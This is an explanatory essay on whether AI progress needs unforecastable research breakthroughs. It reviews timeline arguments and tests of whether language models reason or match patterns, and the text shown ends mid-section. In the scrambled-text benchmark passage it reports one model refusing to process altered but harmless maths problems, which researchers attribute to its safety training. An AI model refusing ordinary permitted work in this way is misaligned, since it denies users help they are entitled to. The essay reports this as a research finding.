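# The argument that AI needs research breakthroughs whose timing cannot be forecast

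## The argument and its versions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people across almost all mental tasks. It could do most of the skilled mental work that people are now paid for, such as engineering, legal drafting and research, so when it arrives matters to many plans. Forecasters often estimate the date by plotting how well AI systems have done on some measure each year and extending the trend until it reaches the human level. A number of researchers and commentators think this method cannot work. They think present systems lack something that further improvements of the same kind will not provide, that somebody will have to discover it, and that nobody can predict when a discovery will happen.

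Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Today's AI systems match patterns. They produce an answer because the input resembles earlier examples, without working out what the problem requires.
2. Much skilled work needs analytic reasoning, which means deriving an answer from the structure of a problem, so that the method still works when surface details change or the problem is new.
3. Scaling (adding computing power, data or parameters while the basic method stays the same) will not supply analytic reasoning.
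4. So the field needs breakthroughs, new ideas that make possible what existing methods could not reach at any practical scale.
5. Nobody can forecast when such ideas will come.

Therefore nobody can forecast when machines will automate most skilled mental work.

The first three premises are claims about machines and work, and evidence can count against them. Premise 4 follows from them if machines are to do the work at all. Premise 5 is about forecasting in general and isn't specific to AI.

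Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, put the last three premises into a single paragraph of *If We Succeed* (2022). He called it "overly optimistic" to think more data or computing power would be enough, and said that conceptual breakthroughs were needed in several areas and were "inherently unpredictable". He also quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who guessed in 1977 that the job would take "five to 500 years". Russell wrote this before ChatGPT was released. According to a summary of a February 2026 podcast by Stellar Moments (2026), he still thought AGI was several major breakthroughs away.

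### How the systems learn

Premises 1 and 3 are mainly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn by predicting text. Such a network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of

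$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over an enormous body of text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nobody gives the network rules of grammar or a list of facts. It picks up whatever helps with the guess.

Premise 1 gets much of its plausibility from the idea that a system that learns by imitating text may have learned only what text looks like. But this can't be safely inferred from the training task, because the task does not determine how the network learns to do it. A network that has to predict the number after an equals sign will do better if it can do the sum. In George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes the related point that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a narrow training task can produce a broad ability.

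Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on a second training stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests to pass. It writes several attempts, each with intermediate steps (the chain of thought) and a final answer. In the simplest scheme, the checker gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. If three of sixteen attempts succeed, the model becomes more likely to do whatever those three did. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

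The change matters because reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, whereas the first stage of training rewards it for matching what people wrote. A solution unlike any human one gets full reward if its answer passes the check, so "it only predicts text" no longer describes how these systems learn. But the checker also rewards lucky guesses and remembered answers, and the method works only where a checker exists. Nobody has one for a delicate negotiation or for the choice of a research question. A sceptic can therefore reply that reinforcement learning has given models more patterns in a few fields with checkable answers and done little else.

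The record so far is consistent with both readings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written for policymakers, finds that reasoning systems have improved particularly in mathematics, coding and science, where many answers are easy to check. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment also traces a growing share of recent progress to training after the first stage, and finds that leading models still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. These uneven results show that the systems do not reason reliably everywhere. To support the rest of the argument, however, premise 1 needs the stronger claim that the systems never reason, which the results do not establish.

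### "Routine" work and pattern matching

Premise 2 is easily confused with a distinction that labour economists have used for more than twenty years. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked which tasks a computer can take over from a worker. They called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them down, however easily they perform it. They divided non-routine mental tasks into analytic ones, which depend on solving problems, and interactive ones, which depend on complex communication.

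Their model of production is short:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is non-routine labour and $C$ is computer capital. $L_R$ and $C$ are added together inside the bracket because computers and routine workers can do each other's jobs, while $L_N$ is outside it. When computers become cheaper, firms buy more of them, the need for routine workers shrinks, and each hour of non-routine work yields more. American data for 1960 to 1998 fitted the model well. From the 1970s routine labour declined and non-routine analytic and interactive labour rose, chiefly in the industries that computerised fastest. The model accounts for about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

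Whether a task is routine does not depend on whether it involves pattern matching. The paper counts deciphering scrawled handwriting on a cheque as non-routine, since no programmer could state the rules for it, yet reading handwriting is a clear case of pattern matching. Long division is wholly routine but is not pattern matching, because the method works on numbers that nobody has divided before. Autor and colleagues treated pattern-recognising software separately, setting neural networks aside in a footnote as a technology still under development that had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

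So a finding that some job consists mostly of non-routine tasks does not show that a pattern matcher cannot do it. Premise 2 needs separate evidence that skilled workers often meet problems where resemblance to earlier cases gives the wrong answer.

The argument also depends on an inference from how people do a job to what the job requires. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A machine can sometimes produce the output without the skill. The 2003 paper gives the example of cash machines, which took over much of a bank teller's work although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

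### Two conclusions in one essay

The fullest short statement of the whole argument is Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard defines AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as a human does, and at a human level of competence. She names six problems of basic research that stand in the way:

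- hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into nested sub-tasks
- continual learning, or lasting learning during use
- learning from video
- data efficiency, or learning from few examples
- generalisation to unfamiliar cases
- reliability

She argues that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six problems, so reaching AGI will take as long as solving them.

She then concludes that AGI is very unlikely within the next five to ten years. Beyond that, it seems to her impossible "in a quite fundamental sense" to say whether it is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away.

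These are different claims, and they pull against each other. Somebody who has no idea when a thing will happen has no grounds for excluding the next ten years. To exclude them one must know something about the pace of discovery, and premise 5 was supposed to deny exactly that knowledge. How much one must know becomes clear from the figure in another of her essays, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025): a chance well below 1 in 1,000 that AGI arrives before the end of 2032. Suppose that the last missing idea had the same chance $h$ of turning up in each of those seven years, and that AGI followed at once. Then

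$$1-(1-h)^7 < 0.001$$

and $h$ must be below about 1 in 7,000 per year, which implies an average wait of some 7,000 years. Bouchard believes nothing of the sort. Her low figure has to come from somewhere other than the unpredictability of discovery.

Part of the argument rests on the number of problems. If each of the six had an independent one-in-three chance of being solved within the period, the chance of solving all six would be about 1 in 730. But the problems are hardly independent, since data efficiency and generalisation are closely related and one idea might solve both. The calculation also relies on the one-in-three figure, which is itself a forecast.

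In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), Bouchard adds the premise that a new approach, even if somebody found it soon, would almost certainly need more than seven years to become a working AGI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that LLMs had gone in seven years from a paper or two to passing doctoral examinations in every field, which anyone in 2018 would have called extremely unlikely. He wrote of the delay, "It can be long, it can be short, who knows." Bouchard answered that the seven years had not produced AGI, and that even the optimists' dates imply nine to fourteen years from first demonstration to finished system. Her answer is fair if Byrnes meant to show that seven years are enough, but his objection only needs to cast doubt on her claim that they are almost certainly too few. A single precedent that got so far in seven years is poor support for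 that claim.

Finally, her figure needs premise 3 to be nearly certain, since any real chance that scaling suffices by 2032 would raise the probability far above 1 in 1,000. One of her several grounds for the premise is a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, which she says shows that another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the one so far would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Another was that no LLM had yet produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. This no longer holds. In October 2026 a profile carried by Mint, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, listed proving abstract mathematical conjectures among the things AI can already do.

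Bouchard partly concedes the point about timing in a footnote. She writes that her claim about learning from video is that "we have no idea when it will be solved", not that a solution within seven years is known to be extremely unlikely.

### Three positions on the date

People who agree that something is missing disagree widely about what follows for the calendar.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, writes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) that AGI will not come this decade and that the field is not even close. This is a forecast that could turn out wrong by 2030, so Marcus cannot also accept premise 5 in its strict form. The forecast also depends heavily on his definition of AGI, which requires every cognitive capability that humans have, up to inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. Most skilled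 work requires much less, so automation could advance a long way before any machine met that standard.

Marcus took the definition from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who draws a nearly opposite conclusion from it. Hassabis agrees that current systems lack important abilities, including continual learning. But in an interview quoted by The AI Corner (2026), he put the gap at perhaps "one or 2 things" on top of methods already known to work, and he expects researchers to close it soon. Bouchard, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, finds his short dates incongruous with his list of what is missing. But one can consistently believe that ideas are missing and expect them soon, if the gap is small and many people are working on it. Hassabis does have to reject premise 5, and his own record gives little support for doing so. As Tom's Guide recounts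 in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he gave five to ten years in December 2025 and was speaking of about 2030 by May 2026. By October he had come down to two to three years. The first range began at the end of 2030 and the last one ends in 2029, so two ranges he gave within a year do not overlap.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go further than Hassabis by disputing premise 4. They argue that most of the remaining progress to AGI needs only business-as-usual research and engineering.

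Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI smarter than humans would be lethally dangerous, write that a breakthrough in AI might take another ten years or might come tomorrow. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of Leo Szilard, who could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They write that not knowing when the breakthrough will come "is not the same as knowing that it's a long way off", and they conclude that governments should act now.

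This is the only one of the three positions that premise 5 supports without further premises, and it does not imply that there is plenty of time. Bouchard does not object to it. She says in the same footnote that she would not have written her post if people were saying they had no idea when AGI would arrive.

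## What "pattern matching" means and how it is tested

People who say that AI systems only match patterns can mean several different things by it. Take a simple problem that a model may have met in training. Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3, and the question is how many whole eggs she has. The model answers 21, which is right, and it could have got there in any of four ways:

- Recall. The text resembles a stored problem closely enough to bring back its answer, 21.
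- Template filling. The model identifies a familiar type of problem and puts the numbers into the solution it has learned for that type, here "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third".
- A heuristic, or rule of thumb that works most of the time, such as "if something happens to some of the items, subtract them".
- A learned general procedure. The model works out what the story implies about the number of whole eggs and does the sums that follow.

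Altered versions of the problem can show which of these happened, since one right answer isn't enough to tell. With 5 boxes and 2 broken eggs, the answer is 28, but a model that relies on recall will still answer 21. If Anna buys 4 eggs, then 6 more, and breaks 3, the template gives 21 again, while the heuristic correctly subtracts the 3. If she buys the original 4 boxes and paints 3 eggs instead of breaking them, all 24 are whole, and only the general procedure gives 24.

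The predictions carry over to problems of other kinds:

| Alteration | Recall | Template filling | Heuristic | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Right, if the match survives | Right | Right | Right |
| New numbers | Wrong | Right, apart from slips in arithmetic | Usually right | Right, apart from slips in arithmetic |
| An irrelevant detail added | Right, if the match survives | Often wrong | Wrong if the detail sets off the rule | Right |
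| Same look, different requirement | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Same method, many more steps | Wrong | Wrong beyond the length it covers | Unreliable | Right, apart from slips, which add up |

A general procedure of this kind counts as analytic reasoning under premise 2, even though the network learned it from examples. If "pattern matching" means everything a network learns from examples, it includes such procedures. Premise 1 is then true of every network that learns from examples, but it doesn't imply that the network will fail on unfamiliar problems. For the argument to hold, premise 1 must mean, more narrowly, that models depend on recall, templates and heuristics. A model may also use different methods on different problems, so evidence that it recalled one answer doesn't show how it reached the others.

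### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes details of a problem and checks whether a solver responds to what the altered problem requires. Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on the original and altered problems. The drop in accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much the model had memorised, as a little algebra shows.

Suppose that a model has memorised a share $r$ of the original problems, and that it can work out a share $s$ of all problems, memorised or not. Its accuracy on the originals is

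$$r + (1-r)\,s$$

If the alteration makes memory useless, accuracy falls to $s$, the share of problems the model can solve unaided. The drop is $r(1-s)$, where $r$ is the share it has memorised. A model that has memorised half the problems loses only 5 points if it can solve 90 per cent unaided, but 30 if it can solve only 40 per cent. If the alteration instead leads the model to give the old answer to every problem it has memorised, accuracy falls to $(1-r)\,s$ and the drop is $r$, however capable the model is. Alterations that prompt the old answer are therefore much better at exposing recall.

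Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than pattern matching. The altered problems may be harder or less clear, or the model may refuse to answer or reach its length limit. The drop may also be due to chance. With $n$ questions and accuracy $a$, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, or 3 points for 100 questions at 90 per cent, so a gap of 4 or 5 points between two such sets is weak evidence of a real difference.

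A good score on altered problems is also limited evidence that a model does more than match patterns, since developers can train models on the problems once they are published. This is one reason some researchers prefer wholly new puzzles, such as those in the ARC-AGI tests.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, an early test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions for testing AI, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled each problem's blanks in 50 ways and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Most models scored lower than on the originals. Google's small Gemma2-9b fell from 87 to 79.1 per cent and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53 to 41.4. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

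The team concluded that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning. They acknowledged that this goes beyond remembering words, since a model can match fairly abstract sequences of steps, so the process they describe is closest to template filling. But the strongest models' scores fell only slightly. GPT-4o went from 95 to 94.9 per cent, and o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, from 96 to 92.7.

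Even the larger drops look less solid after a reanalysis. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change, and 5 of those changes lost significance under all four alternative prompts the team tried. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the number of digits and judged the difference harmless. In an appendix, they accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of an earlier group of critics, but they reject those assumptions.

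A second experiment in the 2024 paper holds up better. The researchers added a detail to each problem that sounds relevant but isn't. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A model using the subtraction heuristic would make this mistake, and it was common. GPT-4o scored 63.1 per cent on problems with such details, against 94.9 per cent without them. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 80.7 to 18 per cent.

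Some of these mistakes are defensible, because a pupil who has learned that examiners rarely mention anything without a purpose might also wonder why the question mentions the small kiwis. But this defence doesn't cover every case. When one question gave current prices and mentioned that they had been 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview calculated the bill at last year's prices, although the question asked what the buyer should pay now.

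Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant details, so their criticism does not apply to this result. However, the gap was already narrowing among 2024 models, from 32 points for GPT-4o to 15 for o1-preview, which scored 77.4 per cent. o1-preview still scored 94 per cent on problems lengthened with two relevant conditions, while GPT-4o-mini scored 72.4 and the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9b 41.8. Neither study includes a model released after 2024. Researchers have since tested newer models on problems altered in other ways.

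### Removing the trick from a riddle

Riddles are a good place to look for memorized answers that mislead, because the internet is full of riddles and their answers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

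A solver who remembers the riddle, or who has only learned that questions of this form contain a trick, will mention the horse. A solver who works out what the question requires will instead count the days.

The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and repeated each item ten times, which produced 5,400 responses. Another model graded the responses, and its grades mostly matched those of a person who independently graded 240 of them. The researchers also tested 100 adults at Princeton, who each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

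Models and people showed opposite patterns. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which the models were given the first 40 per cent of each real riddle's words and told to continue the riddle exactly.

| | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Real riddles completed nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models together | 84.9% | 50.7% | 3% to 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
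| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Of the models' mistakes on altered riddles, 90.8 per cent involved treating the question as a trick. People tended to err the other way, and 57.6 per cent of their mistakes on real riddles came from taking the question literally.

The cowboy pair was also awkward to score. A horse called Sunday is consistent with the altered story, so the researchers accepted that answer as correct and recorded separately that the solver had looked for a trick. They had originally planned to accept only the intended answers, but found that several items allowed others. Both scorings give the same overall pattern. In many pairs the old answer is wrong. For example, one altered riddle describes something that has keys and can open locks, which a piano can't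 do.

The memorisation check gives direct evidence of recall. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. As expected, when a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. That reduction in odds would lower an even chance of solving the altered version to about 43 per cent.

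This effect is modest, and word-for-word recall can't explain the whole gap. Qwen3.5 completed only one of the 30 riddles nearly word for word, yet its score fell by 23 points. It closely paraphrased many of the others, so looser recall may explain part of the drop, and a general tendency to treat questions as trick questions may explain the rest.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most important exception. It had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only an estimated 3.4 per cent of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 77.8 per cent for Claude. It also did better than the people tested on both kinds of riddle. Its results show that a language model can memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly, so the failure isn't inherent in systems of this kind.

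The design also limits what the other eight results show. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, so none could write out a chain of thought before answering. How much this matters is uncertain. According to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without a chain of thought, leading models can reliably track data through five or six linked steps. Most of the altered riddles need fewer, so the models probably had enough capacity to solve them. But unlike the people, they had no chance to reconsider their first answer. The comparison on real riddles is also uneven, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept answers from models that did.

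The models' habit of expecting a trick is also reasonable, because someone who tells a short story and asks how it is possible usually has one in mind. The researchers reply that whether this is called pattern matching or sensible statistics makes no difference, because the models did not examine the content of the question either way. This fairly describes most of the models when they had to answer at once, but it doesn't show what they would do with time to think.

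### Scrambling the text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) let models reason at length. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and altered the text without changing the mathematics. A simple program can undo each of their 13 alterations. Some reverse the order of the words or letters. Others swap words for their opposites and supply a key, mix in a second problem, or lay the text out in a grid to be read in a zigzag. The prompt explains how to recover the original for every alteration except the simplest, which only inserts double negatives.

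The results varied widely among the eight models. Averaged over the alterations, accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's drop was mostly due to its refusing to process the scrambled text, which doesn't show whether it could have solved the problems. The researchers suspect that its safety training leads it to treat such text as an attempt to trick it. The other five were open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. Among these, accuracy fell by 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B and 47 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

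Some failures persisted even in models that reasoned at length. The clearest occurred when text ran down one column of a grid and up the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65 per cent of the 2024 problems in this format, compared with 99 per cent when the text ran along the rows. The open-weight Qwen3-30B solved about 1 per cent with columns and 16 per cent with rows.

Columns are awkward for models because a model receives the grid as one long string of tokens and has to count positions to find which character sits below which, whereas a person can look straight down the page. The failure therefore probably has more to do with reading the problem than with solving it, but the model still fails to carry out a simple rule that the prompt states in full.

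The researchers also found a failure that didn't depend on scrambling. They put several unrelated problems into one query and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they saw it alone, while the three proprietary models held up better. In some of the open-weight models, the researchers also measured attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. While those models worked on the final problem, their middle and later layers still gave 10 to 16.5 per cent of their attention to the earlier problems. The researchers conclude that old reasoning steps interfere with new ones and that future designs should let a model clear the old steps. The attention measurements support this explanation but don't show that attention to the earlier problems caused the errors.

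The output limit may have made some open-weight models look worse. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens for each scrambled problem and counted any answer that hit the limit as wrong. On one alteration, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

GPT-5.4 could in principle have scored highly by unscrambling the problems and then remembering their solutions, since the answers to these competition problems are public. But the small drop in its score shows that it doesn't depend on the familiar wording. The model also had to decode a long stretch of text correctly, and neither recall nor a template could supply the result for a text it had never seen in that form.

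### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Some problems become longer without needing any new idea. In the Tower of Hanoi a player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the whole stack, the player has to move the $n-1$ smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

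$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Someone who knows the method needs only more patience for a taller stack.

Researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models from early 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks and hardly ever with eight or more. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved it in 18.2 per cent of attempts with eight disks and practically never with nine. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm made no real difference. The team concluded that the models had not developed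 problem-solving abilities that generalise.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and blamed the design of the experiments. It credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of its objections are much stronger than others.

One explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for $n$ disks needs roughly $10(2^n - 1)$ tokens. Twelve disks take 40,950 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but thirteen take 81,910. So the limit can explain failures with thirteen or more disks, and the Apple team removed those cases from the revised version of their paper. It can't explain failures with eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

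Lawsen then suggests that the models deliberately stopped early, and cites an informal replication in which a model stopped to avoid making its answer too long. The Apple team's data count against this as the main cause, because stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list, and the models made wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks, it came within the first 100 or so.

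An accumulation of small errors is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. A solver that gets each move right with probability $q$ completes $m$ moves with probability $q^m$. At 99 per cent per move, it finishes five disks 73 per cent of the time and eight disks 8 per cent of the time, which looks like a collapse even though its error rate per move is constant. But Claude did better than that with five disks. If it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, it made about one error in 600 moves, and at that rate it should have finished eight disks about two times in three. It did worse, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. The Apple team also found cases where it got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

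Lawsen is clearly right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, there is no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team had marked models as failing these cases. They later restricted the test to fewer than six pairs. But the models had already mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings.

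The last objection is that models can solve the Tower of Hanoi if they are allowed to answer in another form. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but more would not help much, because the program is a standard exercise that the models had surely seen in training. Shojaee and colleagues also make this point. The result is odd for both sides, since writing the program could be pure recall, while carrying it out for hundreds of moves requires following a procedure.

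The same familiarity weakens the Apple team's finding that supplying the algorithm did not help. If the models already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, supplying it gave them no new information. The team repeated the experiment on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got the same result. But the algorithm they supplied there was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it by hand takes much more work than copying out a list of steps.

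Two results about models from early 2025 still stand after the dispute. First, the models went wrong a few dozen moves into a method that they could write down as a program. Second, they failed at an 11-step River Crossing but made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The Apple team suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing, which would be a sign that they depend on familiar material. That explanation is doubtful, because three pairs with a boat for two is the classic form of the puzzle. River Crossing also requires a solver to choose among many possible crossings and check every person's position after each one, whereas a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi. The models may have done worse at River Crossing because each step is harder. Both results are compatible with models having learned general procedures that they carry out unreliably.

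## Whether pattern matching excludes reasoning

A model that gives the original riddle's answer to an altered version has matched a pattern on that riddle. Concluding from this that the model cannot reason requires assuming that a system can't both match patterns and reason. Some sceptics defend this assumption by pointing to how neural networks are built. Others contrast the networks with people, who they believe reason from an understanding of how the world works.

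### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer processes every token at once, and each token can draw on information from earlier tokens. Because a long problem gets no more layers than a short one, transformers are at a disadvantage when a problem has many steps and each depends on the one before.

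Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and a person is given a list of swaps to apply to them. Swapping the first and second cups gives B A C D E. Swapping the second and fifth then gives B E C D A, and swapping the first and third gives C E B D A. A person who writes down the order after each swap can follow a list of any length, because each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. Giving the final order straight after reading the list is much harder.

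*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much it helps a transformer to write out intermediate steps. In the table, $n$ is the length of the problem.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit (the class TC⁰) |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need a working memory of about $\log n$ |
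| Proportional to $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and some others |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of $n$ (the class P) |

The cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track them. A transformer can therefore solve the problem for lists of any length if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that it can't do so without writing out steps, but nobody has proved this.

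Merrill and Sabharwal prove the positive results by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if it writes one token for each step the machine takes. The proof assumes an idealised transformer with simplified attention, slightly altered internal normalisation and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. The limits in the table hold without the changes to attention and normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for very many steps would probably be impractical.

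*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also proves that a number of steps proportional to the length is enough for rearrangements of five objects. It mentions an earlier finding that worked examples in a prompt can help a model even when their reasoning is wrong. This would make sense if part of the benefit of writing out steps came from the extra computation rather than from copying the examples.

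These theorems remove one reason for thinking that LLMs cannot reason, but they don't show that LLMs do. They prove that suitable parameter values exist, but training may never find them. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, the models used the kind of written steps that the theorems require and still made mistakes.

### Two methods found inside models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on a version of the cups problem and examined their internal activity to see what method they had learned. One tool was a probe, a small classifier used to read a quantity, such as the current order of the cups, from the network's activity at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers used activation patching. They took two lists of moves that differed only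 in the first, copied internal activity from the run on one list into the run on the other, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

Across a range of sizes and designs, the models learned one of two methods. In one of them, each layer combines neighbouring blocks of moves, which is possible because the grouping of the moves makes no difference to the result:

$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

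One layer works out the combined effect of two moves, the next of four and the next of eight. This procedure is general because it doesn't require a particular list to have appeared in training. Since the number of moves doubles with each layer, a network can cover about 1,000 moves in ten layers without writing out intermediate steps. The theoretical limit on what a network of fixed depth can answer immediately may therefore matter little for problems of ordinary length.

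The other method begins with a shortcut, which is to track whether an arrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. This rules out half of the 120 orders. The network then uses the doubling procedure to choose among the rest. The models struggled to do this last step reliably, which sometimes made them much worse on long lists.

Chance largely determined which method a model learned, although the researchers could push a model towards either one with an intermediate training task. They found no sign that any model followed the cups one move at a time through its layers, even though a transformer could in theory do this when the list of moves is short enough for its number of layers. This is direct evidence that a model may not learn a procedure it is able to represent.

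The models in this experiment were trained specifically for a single task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four general-purpose models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, and found no such procedure. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 – 68 =" and used activation patching to find the components that affected the answers. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer's total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

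Most of those neurons followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more probable as answers. No such rule can find 158 by itself, but several together can. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results below 165, only 158 fits all three.

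The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule. When they switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums fell much less. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

This is good evidence for premise 1 in its narrow sense, but the models had to answer at once, so they had no chance to do the calculation column by column. They also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which hides the digits that column subtraction uses. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might work differently. They also suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and design, which would support premise 3, but they did not test whether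 writing out the steps would be enough.

So transformers can learn general procedures, collections of rules of thumb, or a mixture of the two.

### Predicting orbits without the law

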